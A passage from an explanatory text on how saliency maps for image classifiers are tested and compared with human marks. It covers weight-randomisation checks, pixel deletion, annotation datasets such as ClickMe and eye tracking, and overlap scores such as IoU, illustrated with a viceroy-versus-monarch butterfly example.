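(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that scattered dots at random would therefore pass. Plain gradients are noisy, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the classifier.

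Their other objection is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones working as before. If these lower layers don't respond to the smooth green of a leaf, no later layer can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the leaf dark both before and after the randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections that carry signals around the randomised layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in a 34-layer network of this kind, its scores for the 1,000 labels were still clearly correlated with the original scores. If randomising a layer changes the network only a little, a faithful map should also change only a little.

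This helps to explain why relevance propagation does badly on the test. The test still counts against guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no learned weights were left.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounted for some of the differences but not most of them. The second repair randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

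q = (ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original).

Here ξ is the entropy of the map's values, which is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over the range. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, and none produced maps that became as disordered as a random map.

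Recent papers still use the test, with changes. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduced a method based on wavelets, which describe an image by its detail at several scales. It found that the method's maps for an 18-layer network changed significantly as more layers were randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every layer, leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and averages over 565 images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a given task. Whether a method passes depends on how many layers are random and how the maps are compared, so there is no single current list of methods that pass.

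| Method | Map after the weights become random | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Noise alone would lower the similarity |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | SSIM stayed about as high as for guided backpropagation |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Passes only if the comparison includes signs |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Does well when researchers cover parts of the image |
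| Relevance propagation | Keeps much of its structure when only the top layers are random | The intact lower layers account for part of this |
| LIME | Becomes uniform | The random network no longer responded to the superpixels |

### Removing and restoring pixels

Randomising the weights can expose a map that ignores the network, but it cannot show whether the map marks the right places. For this, researchers leave the network alone and change the image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced them with random colours, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. They summarised the fall as the area over the curve:

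AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], averaged over the images.

L is the number of squares removed, k runs from 0 to L, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. Suppose the viceroy score starts at 6, and after each of three removals it is 4, 3 and 3 in one map's order and 6, 5 and 3 in another's. Both end at 3, but the first order has an AOPC of (0 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2 and the second has an AOPC of (0 + 0 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.

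Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They removed 100 squares, or 15.7% of the area, from each image and repeated this ten times. Relevance propagation had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, came second. On one dataset, the plain gradient did worse than removing squares in random order. The network had been trained on a different dataset, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

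Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with RISE, are the best-known versions of this test. Deletion removes the most salient pixels first and plots the probability of the label, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a large area is good. Both depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map in which the black line is slightly brighter than the orange gets the same result as one in which it is a hundred times brighter.

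The main objection is that the altered images, like LIME's partly grey copies, are unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because of their strangeness rather than the loss of evidence. The choice of filling also matters, as a simple case shows. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, replacing the value x_i with b changes the score by

w_i × (b − x_i).

Suppose a pixel on the black line has a brightness of 0 and a weight of −3, because darkness there favours "viceroy". Filling it with orange of brightness 0.6 lowers the score by 1.8, while filling it with black changes nothing. The best order for removing pixels therefore depends on the filling, even though the classifier is the same. Elisha and colleagues found that the trends in their results held up when they used blur or noise instead of black. This gives some reassurance about averages over many images,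 but less about a single detail such as this thin black line.

One response is to train a new network on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels held information that the new network could not replace. But this tests a different network from the one the map was made for. If the black line is missing from every training image, the new network can learn to use the wing border instead and be just as accurate, even if the original relied entirely on the line.

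Deletion and insertion also track only one label's score. Elisha and colleagues note that these tests don't measure whether a map separates a class from a similar one. In the earlier example, the orange wings added 4 points to both scores and the black line added 2 to the viceroy's alone. Removing the orange first lowers the viceroy score by 4, so ordinary deletion gives a better result to a map that marks the orange. The monarch score also falls by 4, however, so the viceroy still leads by 2. Removing the line lowers the viceroy score by only 2 points but eliminates its lead.

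Elisha and colleagues track the difference between the probabilities of the predicted label and a rival label. They black out the most salient 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and calculate the area under the curve of the rival's probability minus the predicted label's. A large area means that the classifier used the removed regions to distinguish the two labels.

### Images with known evidence

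Covering pixels always leaves some doubt about why the classifier's output changed. Researchers can reduce this doubt by building the images themselves, so they know in advance where the evidence is. FunnyBirds uses computer-drawn birds assembled from separate parts, and CLEVR-XAI uses computer-drawn scenes with questions about particular objects. Other researchers alter ordinary photographs, for instance by adding a coloured square that predicts the label.

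The same could be done for butterflies. A program could draw thousands of orange wings, with a black line on the viceroys and no other difference between the species. A network that told them apart would have to depend on the line, and a contrastive map that marked something else would be wrong. A map may have more trouble showing the evidence for a drawn monarch, which would be the stretch of plain wing where the line is missing. The test is limited because the drawn wings need their own classifier, and a method that works on a classifier with one possible cue may fail on one that has learned from photographs, which offer dozens.

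Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built their images from real photographs and used networks that already existed. They put four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two of them showing the target class. Positive saliency should then fall on those two, and a measure called precision gives the share that does:

precision = positive saliency on the target photographs / all positive saliency.

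If 60 of 80 units fall on the target photographs, precision is 0.75. Randomly spread scores would give a precision of about 0.5. A second measure, specificity, is the negative share of the saliency on the other two photographs.

Precision was much higher for cats and sports cars than for two similar breeds of mountain dog. On the full set of 10,000 grids, covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels, every method had an average specificity below 0.6 with ResNet50, the larger of the two networks. Fresz and colleagues recommend relevance propagation and SHAP, a family of methods that includes averaging over every order of adding features, although both had clear weaknesses.

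This test assumes that evidence for a class lies only in pictures of that class, which is doubtful when classes look alike. In a grid of viceroys and monarchs, the monarchs' orange wings would raise the viceroy score, and a faithful pointwise map would lose precision for marking them. A low result may also mean that the map is accurate but the network is bad. In a transformer, attention can carry evidence from one photograph in the grid to another. Fresz and colleagues also admit that a map that marked a single pixel on a target photograph would get a perfect score.

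### How far the tests agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used tools from psychological testing to check whether a researcher choosing a method by its test results would get the same answer with another set of pictures or another test. They concluded that measures of faithfulness can be statistically unreliable, that researchers calculate them inconsistently, and that rankings of methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

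Fresz and colleagues applied the same approach to their grids. They treated each grid as a judge who ranks the saliency methods, and measured how well the judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are random. For precision with ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 on the cats and cars and 0.71 on the full set, so the grids in the full set disagreed 29% as much as random rankings would. With the smaller network, VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6. A ranking of methods by precision is therefore fairly stable from picture to picture on one network, but it may not carry over to another.

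Fresz and colleagues found that different measures usually ranked the methods differently, and that no method did well on all of them. B-cos, a type of network designed to provide its own maps, had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because its maps contain hardly any negative values. The grids that were difficult also mostly differed from method to method, except where the network itself separated the classes poorly.

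The tests that disagree most are randomising the network's weights and covering parts of the image. Binder and colleagues ran both on the same methods. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than the gradient methods when the weights were random, but substantially better when the researchers replaced patches of the image with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation may do well on the covering test because edges often coincide with the object, and covering the object lowers the classifier's score whether or not the map depended on the network. If so, a good result on a covering test is not enough to show that a map reflects the classifier without the randomisation test.

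Human judgement cannot establish whether a saliency map reflects the classifier either. Lu and colleagues revealed images to about 3,200 online workers, starting with the most salient pixels, and recorded how soon they recognised the content. None of the four automated tests they tried ranked the saliency methods in the same order as the workers. But the experiment measured which pixels help people recognise an image, and a classifier may use different ones.

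Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from their experiments that existing evaluations do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison of saliency maps, since each rests on different assumptions. That seems right for rankings that reduce every method to one number. It matters less for a test with a narrow purpose, such as checking whether a map stays the same when the network's learned weights are destroyed. A clear failure on such a test is good reason to reject a method, though a pass only shows that the method is worth testing further.

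### What the impossibility results rule out

Some limits would remain even if every test were reliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would have if its function were the entire network's output.

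The theorem concerns someone who has only the map and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within a certain range. It has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. A black image usually does.
- The family of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

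Suppose the person must decide between two behaviours, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". Specificity is here the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each taken for the network on which the person does worst. For any rule that uses only the map,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can be guaranteed to beat a coin.

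The darkness x of the viceroy's line, again 2 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline, shows why. Consider three networks in which the line adds a different function to the score, the first being the one from the earlier example:

- f(x) = min(x, 1)
- g(x) = x/2
- h(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x after that

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph, so a complete and linear method gives the line a value of 1 for all of them. But making the line slightly darker leaves the first score unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. The value depends on the function at both ends of the path, while the effect of a slight change depends only on the function near the photograph. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that networks that behave in these different ways exist for any pair of behaviours and any value on the map.

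These maps can still be informative despite the theorem. In all three networks, removing the line's darkness lowers the score by exactly 1 point, as the map indicates. The theorem doesn't cover this change because it reaches the baseline. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce networks like h. Most methods give the right answer for linear models, and the plain gradient does for sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM and RISE because they are not complete, but that isn't evidence that they do better.

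Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the map predicted the effect. On image data, integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. However, each feature was a single pixel, which seldom has much effect on a label, so the result may understate how well the maps work for whole regions such as a hindwing. They advise defining the question first and then answering it directly by running the network many times on suitably altered inputs.

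*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The viceroy's black line and its single row of white border marks are correlated in this way, since nearly every viceroy has both. As with the two bird networks of Pazzani and colleagues, one network may rely on the line and another on the border marks. A ranking that stayed the same for both networks would be wrong about at least one of them, so each network has to be checked separately.

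### A check for the viceroy map

For the photograph of the viceroy, these tests suggest the following procedure:

1. Decide on the question, here "why viceroy and not monarch?", and fix the method, layer, baseline and treatment of signs before looking at the map.
2. Randomise all the network's weights and compute the map again with the same settings. Run an edge detector on the photograph as well. If the random network's map still shows the line as before, choose another method. If the edge detector's output resembles the original map, don't take the neat outline as evidence.
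3. Paint over the black line with the orange of the wing beside it and record the viceroy score minus the monarch score. Then paint over a strip of the same size elsewhere on the wing. If the lead falls from 2 to 0 in the first case and only to 1.9 in the second, the network depends on the line.
4. Repeat step 3 with a blurred filling and a realistic one. If the result holds for only one filling, the filling may be the cause.
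5. Cover the white border marks alone, and then the marks and the line together. If the lead survives either change alone but not both, each cue can replace the other, and a map that marks only one of them is incomplete.
6. Repeat the procedure on a few dozen other viceroys, using the same trained network that people will rely on.

If the map marks the line, but painting over the line doesn't change the network's output even when the border is also covered, then the map is wrong about this network, however closely it matches the expert's drawing.

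## Recording what people would point to

A map that passes these checks can be compared with human marks, the regions that people indicate as important for a label. People can draw these regions, click on them, box them or look at them, and the marks depend on the instructions. A box around the viceroy covers the whole insect. A novice asked to mark the important parts will probably choose the orange wings, while the expert marks one black line.

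### Borrowed boxes and outlines

The easiest marks to get are those that already exist. Many collections of photographs made to train programs to find objects come with a box or an exact outline around each object. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight datasets for evaluating saliency maps, several of them from such collections. Their pet set has 7,390 photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, and their object set has 4,318 photographs of 20 kinds of object. In both, they use the outline of the animal or object as a proxy for a human explanation, reasoning that it covers what a person would point to when asked why the picture shows a cat or a dog.

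The whole animal is a plausible answer to why a photograph shows a cat, but a poor answer to why it shows one breed and not a similar one. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a box around the viceroy might measure 120 by 100 pixels. The black line, 4 pixels wide and perhaps 60 long, would fill 2% of it. A map that highlighted the wing border or the head would also lie inside the box. Boxes and outlines can therefore help to show whether a classifier relied on the object or its surroundings, but not whether it relied on the right part of the object.

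Boxes and outlines also fail when the evidence is the absence of something. The security set in Saliency-Bench has 17,654 X-ray images of luggage. Half show a prohibited item with a box around it, and the other half have no marks because there is nothing to box. An outline of a monarch doesn't single out the plain stretch of hindwing that distinguishes it from a viceroy.

### Drawing the regions that explain a label

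In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked online workers to lasso with the mouse the "salient area(s) that explain the target 'object' in the image". Ten workers marked each of 100 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object. The researchers combined the ten drawings of each photograph into one map, where each pixel's value reflects how many workers included it. In pictures of animals, faces tended to get the highest values.

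Mohseni and colleagues then deleted everything outside the object's exact outline to remove errors from unsteady hands. This also deleted any part of the background that workers had marked as a reason. If several workers had circled the rails as a reason for "train", the finished mask would not show them, and a classifier that used the rails would seem to disagree with people.

Mohseni and colleagues scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 cat and dog photographs against both the drawings and plain outlines, to find out whether the drawings add anything. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90, so for these animals most of the result depended on where the object was. But when 200 other workers rated how well the maps explained the label, their ratings correlated at 0.43 with the drawing scores and only 0.27 with the outline scores. The drawings evidently capture more of what people want from an explanation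 than the outlines do.

People often mark the background when they are free to. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023), participants selected the areas relevant to the label of a scene. The areas they selected by hand were about as large as those their eyes had covered for pictures of objects, but much larger for indoor scenes and landscapes. The selections also varied a great deal from person to person, which is understandable because almost anything in a picture of a kitchen can help identify it as a kitchen.

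### Clicking until a partner recognises the picture

A cautious person asked to draw a region can circle the whole butterfly, because there is no penalty for drawing a larger one. Clicktionary, a game that Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) describe in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, encourages players to reveal as little as possible. The teacher sees a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels, and the student sees a blank canvas. The teacher drags the mouse to reveal squares of 18 by 18 pixels while the student types guesses. Once the teacher starts, new squares keep appearing under the cursor, each next to the last, until the student is right, so the teacher has to choose the starting point carefully and can't scatter squares over the picture. A pair gets a better score if it needs fewer squares.

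The finished map shows the number of squares at each pixel, averaged over all the pairs. In a photograph of glasses, the frame got more squares than the lenses. Two experiments, with 46 and 14 people, each covered 100 ImageNet photographs, and later studies use these 200 images. To measure agreement, Linsley and colleagues divided the players at random into two halves, averaged the maps in each half and computed the rank correlation between the two averages. The correlation was 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. A third experiment, with 12 people and other photographs, gave 0.85.

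Pairing up players online proved too slow for a large collection. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees the label above the photograph and paints the parts most informative for recognising the object. Each painted square of 14 by 14 pixels reveals 21 by 21 pixels to the network, which receives no other part of the photograph. The round ends when the label is among the network's top five predictions, or after 7 seconds, and the player earns points for the time left. Over about eight months in 2017, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs, an average of 2.4 per photograph.

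The average rank correlation between two players' maps of the same photograph was 0.58. For maps of two different photographs it was 0.18, probably in part because players tend to paint near the centre, a bias that *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports in the average ClickMe map. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), a review by the group behind the game, describes the maps as highly consistent across individuals. Given the two correlations, "moderately consistent" seems a fairer description of single players' maps.

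ClickMe players show little sign of having learned to mark what their partner, a neural network, responds to. The 200 most active players succeeded in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and the second half of their games. For ten photographs that appeared in both ClickMe and Clicktionary, the maps from the two games had a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.55 between the first two Clicktionary experiments on the photographs they shared.

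Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the painted parts are enough for recognition. They showed 120 people pictures for 0.4 seconds with most of the image hidden and asked whether each contained an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had ranked highest, and its accuracy levelled off once 6% of the pixels were visible. The other group saw the parts that had drawn the attention of people viewing the pictures without a task, and its accuracy kept rising until the whole picture was visible. The painted parts are therefore enough for recognition, although people who see the whole picture may still use others.

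Which parts of an image suffice to classify it depends on the alternatives, and here they were only "animal" and "not an animal". A Clicktionary student who saw a border collie only had to type "dog", so "butterfly" would end the round for the viceroy. In ClickMe, the orange wings might put "viceroy" among the network's five best guesses even if "monarch" ranked above it. Neither game gives players a reason to reveal the black line. Players mostly choose the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the parts that make an object usable, such as the spade of a shovel. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that this preference for the "front" or "face" distinguishes ClickMe maps from outlines.

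Linsley and colleagues describe an earlier game, Bubbles, in which players do have to tell two categories apart. Players study examples of both, then see a blurred picture and sharpen the parts that help them decide between the two. A blurred viceroy still shows its shape and orange wings, but monarchs share these, so players would have to sharpen the line or the border. Linsley and colleagues object that nobody can tell how much players rely on the parts left blurred, and that the game is impractical for many categories. Both objections matter less when the task is to distinguish two similar species.

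### Following people's eyes

Drawings and clicks record what people choose to indicate, while eye tracking records where they looked, whether or not they meant to show it. Stefani and colleagues note that free collections of gaze data are scarce because the equipment is expensive. To avoid that cost, SALICON participants moved a mouse pointer over each picture as they viewed it, in a set of 20,000 photographs. *There is More to Attention* used 1,000 of these photographs as its human reference for judging saliency maps. However, the SALICON participants had no label to explain. On photographs in both collections, the correlation between SALICON and Clicktionary maps was only 0.14, so SALICON is a doubtful reference for what makes an object recognisable.

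Where people look in a picture depends on what they are asked to do. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI* (2022), tracked the eyes of 20 people who first viewed 160 pictures freely, for 5 seconds each. In a second session, the same people saw each picture with its label and typed why the label fitted. Their gaze was more focused on a few features in the second session, and they looked less often at things unrelated to the labelled object.

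Yang and colleagues then expanded the explanation task to 62 people and sorted them by how they moved their eyes. One group of 47 looked at many features, while the other 15 concentrated on a few. Two data scientists rated the typed explanations, and people whose gaze ranged more widely tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48), so the team built its maps from the first group alone. This may be a good filter for the study's 20 everyday categories, such as "zebra" and "umbrella". For the viceroy, it could exclude the person whose gaze is most informative, since an expert might look straight at the hindwing and type one sentence about the line.

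To turn gaze into a map, researchers replace each fixation, a point where the eye rests, with a soft round blob and add up the blobs. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two collections of gaze data recorded on the same photographs. In COCO-Search18, ten people searched 6,202 images for objects such as a clock or a sink, and in COCO-FreeView another ten studied the images for a memory test. The study weights every fixation equally, however long it lasted, so a long look at a decisive detail counts as much as a glance at something irrelevant.

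Gaze recordings can also miss what a person used to recognise an image. According to *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, people can grasp the gist of a scene without moving their eyes, and their first or second fixation already reaches the relevant object. People make roughly three fixations a second, so five seconds of viewing adds about a dozen more, many of which may come after they have recognised the picture.

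Because gaze data is so hard to collect, Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict it. On pictures left out of its training, the predicted maps had an average correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. The researchers then used the network to produce "human" maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs that nobody had viewed in the eye tracker. These maps tended to favour the centre of the picture. Comparing a saliency map with one of these predicted maps means comparing the outputs of two networks. The researchers trained the gaze network first on SALICON, whose viewers had no label to explain, and then on only 160 pictures with gaze data from people who did have one.

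### Marks by specialists

*GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that radiologists can look directly at a target and fail to perceive it. Its collection, one of the newest, covers 346 cancer scans that each combine an image of the body's sugar uptake with an image of its anatomy. One trainee (from a group of six) and one experienced specialist (from a group of seven) read each scan while a device tracked their eyes. When readers noticed a suspicious spot, they pressed a key, and the software proposed a box around it. They then accepted, rejected or resized the box and marked the finding as "certain" or "uncertain". A spot counts as recognised only after the reader has taken these deliberate steps.

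The collection contains 9,030 gaze paths towards a lesion. The exact shape of the boxes is less reliable than the choice of lesion, because the software draws each box from a brightness threshold and readers changed only about 19% of the boxes they accepted. Wu and colleagues also recorded when readers switched between the two kinds of picture, since deciding why a bright spot is malignant requires comparing them.

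Zhang and colleagues include two medical datasets in Saliency-Bench. For 2,625 images of lung nodules, up to four radiologists outlined the nodule independently, and the final mark covers the area that at least half of them included. For 281 scans of pancreatic tumours, a medical student drew the outlines and a radiologist corrected them. An outline explains these labels better than it explains the labels for pets, because these labels mark the presence of a nodule or tumour and the outline shows where it is. An outline would be a poor explanation of why a tumour is one type and not another.

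The table summarises the main collections.

| Collection | What people did | Images | People | How the marks are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, pets | Outlined the animal, with no question about the label | 7,390 | Not relevant to the label | One outline |
| Mohseni and colleagues' masks | Circled the areas that explain the object | 1,100 | 10 per image | Stacked, then cut to the object's outline |
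| Clicktionary | Revealed parts until a person named the object | 200 | 46 and 14 | Averaged over pairs |
| ClickMe | Painted informative parts for a network | 196,499 | 1,235, with about 2.4 maps per image | Averaged over players |
| Yang and colleagues' gaze maps | Typed why the label fits | 160 | 62, of whom 47 count | Fixations blurred and added up |
| GazeXPErT | Found and confirmed lesions | 346 scans | 2 of 13 readers per scan | Each reader's decisions kept separately |
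| Saliency-Bench, lung nodules | Outlined the nodule | 2,625 | Up to 4 radiologists per scan | Area that at least half included |

Most recent work has been on specialist images and eye tracking. For photographs of ordinary objects, researchers still use the clicks from 2017, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) does.

### Who should answer, and to which question

The people who mark the images should be able to make the distinction in the label. Online workers can do this for "dog", but if they receive a photograph labelled "viceroy", they can only mark what makes it look like a butterfly. A classifier that used the black line across the hindwing, which distinguishes viceroys from monarchs, would then agree poorly with them because it used a feature they didn't know about. A simple precaution is to have candidates first sort unlabelled photographs of viceroys and monarchs,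 and to use only the marks of those who succeed.

Novices' marks are still the relevant ones for some purposes, such as finding out whether a saliency map makes sense to visitors to a nature reserve. Researchers could also teach novices the difference with a few examples, as Bubbles does.

Even experts may be wrong about their own reasons. They can recognise an insect from its general appearance and then justify the label with a textbook feature. Clicktionary offers some protection against this because the student, who doesn't know the answer, has to identify the object from the revealed parts. Drawn marks aren't checked this way, but researchers could test them by showing only the marked region to another expert.

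The question also needs to name an alternative. The instructions in the table are only about what explains, reveals or locates one thing. Asking "Why a viceroy and not a monarch?" would make novices' and experts' answers more similar, because both butterflies have orange wings, which rules the wings out as an answer for either group.

### How many people, and what averaging hides

More people make the average map steadier. If r is the correlation between two single people's maps, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the correlation between the averages of two groups of k people:

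R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With ClickMe's r of 0.58, the estimate is 0.81 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of seven. An average of 2.4 maps per photograph is therefore a small number for judging a single photograph, but this matters less when researchers average results over thousands of photographs.

The formula also shows why agreement figures from different games are hard to compare. Clicktionary's 0.88 comes from halves of 11 or 12 pairs each. Working backwards from that figure gives a correlation of only about 0.4 between two single pairs, which is lower than ClickMe's 0.58. The comparison is rough, because the formula is approximate for rank correlations and Linsley and colleagues blurred the ClickMe maps first, which raises agreement. Fel and colleagues consider Clicktionary the more reliable collection, which is right for its average maps, but its players did not necessarily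 agree more with one another. For ClickMe, Fel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between random halves of the players. Such figures often serve as the human ceiling, the upper reference for a classifier, so readers need to know the size of the groups behind them.

The formula counts differences between people as noise, but some are differences in strategy. Linsley and colleagues separated the Clicktionary pairs that needed few squares from those that needed many, and the two groups produced visibly different maps. The pairs that needed few squares concentrated on a few spots. Agreement within each group was still high, at 0.94 and 0.89 in the first experiment. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may discard important information.

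If five experts mark only the viceroy's black line and five mark only the white spots in its border, the average is 0.5 on both features. If all ten mark both, the average is 1 on both. Software that rescales each map to a maximum of 1 makes these results identical, although each expert in the first case found one feature sufficient and all ten in the second wanted both. A classifier that used only the line would match five of the first ten experts perfectly but match their average only in part. If six experts had chosen the line and four the spots, a majority rule would delete the spots.

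Thin features are also easily lost when experts' marks are combined. If two experts trace the same line with strokes 4 pixels wide, but centered 3 pixels apart, keeping only what both marked leaves a line one pixel wide. Blurring the strokes solves this but spreads them over the area on either side of the line. The ClickMe maps, for example, used a blur 49 pixels wide on images of 256 by 256 pixels.

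Storing each person's marks separately avoids most of these losses. The experts could also mark each cue that is sufficient by itself as a separate region, to distinguish "the line or the border" from "the line and the border". A saliency map that showed only the line could then count as a full match with one sufficient cue.

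## Scoring the agreement between a map and people's marks

To score agreement, a program puts the saliency map and the human marks on the same grid and compares them cell by cell. Suppose that a very coarse saliency map of the viceroy has 4 by 4 cells:

- Row 1: 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0
- Row 2: 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1
- Row 3: 0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2
- Row 4: 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0

The expert marks the whole third row, where the black line crosses the hindwing. The map is brightest in that row, but also bright in the row above and faint at both ends of the line. Their agreement score depends on the measure.

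### One point

The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced, uses only the highest point of the map. If that point lies on the marked object, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each label,

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses),

and the final figure is the average over the labels. The highest value in the grid is 0.9, in the third row, so this map scores a hit. It would still be a hit if the rest of the map were bright all over the leaf, or completely dark.

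Some of the maps in the original experiment were only 7 cells across, so the researchers also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object. This margin makes little difference for a large animal, but it would widen the accepted area for the viceroy's black line from 4 pixels to 34.

### Overlapping regions

Other measures compare whole regions. A threshold first turns the map into a region A, which contains every cell with at least that value. If B is the region that the expert marked, intersection over union is

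IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 for regions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. At a threshold of 0.5, A consists of the four central cells. Two of them are in the expert's row, and the two regions together cover six cells, so IoU is 2/6, or 0.33.

Dice, a measure common in medical imaging, counts the overlap twice:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|) = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

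Here it is 4/8, or 0.5. Each measure can be calculated from the other, so Dice adds no information about a single picture. It just gives a higher number for any partial overlap.

Neither measure accounts for how strong the saliency is inside the region, or how far a wrong cell is from the marks. As a result, a small shift can lower the score a lot for thin features. If a map traced the 4-pixel line perfectly but 2 pixels too low, IoU would again be only 2/6.

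IoU also falls when a classifier uses only some of the features that people mark, while the pointing game counts a hit on any one of them. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan use both measures for this reason in *Explanation Alignment*. They trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits in which only the digit could help it classify them. The highest point of its gradient map lay on the digit in 70% of the pictures, but the average IoU was 0.29. A low IoU is therefore weak evidence that a classifier used something other than what people marked.

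### Choosing the threshold

The saliency map and the expert's marks stay the same in every row of this table:

| Threshold | Cells kept | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0.50 |

A fixed threshold can even create the appearance of progress. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) examined methods that find objects using the maps of classifiers trained only on labels. Earlier papers had used thresholds such as 0.15 or 0.2, or had searched for a good one. The accuracy they reported on one test rose from 58.7% in 2016 to 63.0% in 2018. When the researchers gave each method the same amount of tuning and its own best threshold, only one of the later methods beat the 2016 method on average on ImageNet, and by just 0.2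 percentage points. Some newer methods spread the high values over a larger area, which can raise the score at a fixed threshold without raising it at the best threshold.

*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) warns that choosing the best threshold using the same marks used for scoring overestimates performance. In the grid, this would mean picking 0.15 after seeing which row the expert had marked. It is fairer to choose the threshold using other marked photographs and then keep it fixed.

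Researchers can also avoid the choice by combining all the thresholds. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* does this with average precision:

AP = Σ_l precision(τ_l) × [recall(τ_l) − recall(τ_(l−1))].

The thresholds τ_l run from high to low. Here, precision is the fraction of kept cells that the expert marked, and recall is the fraction of marked cells that are kept. For the grid, AP is 0.79, because the two highest values are both in the expert's row.

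### Using all the values

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) measures the share of saliency inside the marks:

share = (sum of the saliency in B) / (sum of all the saliency).

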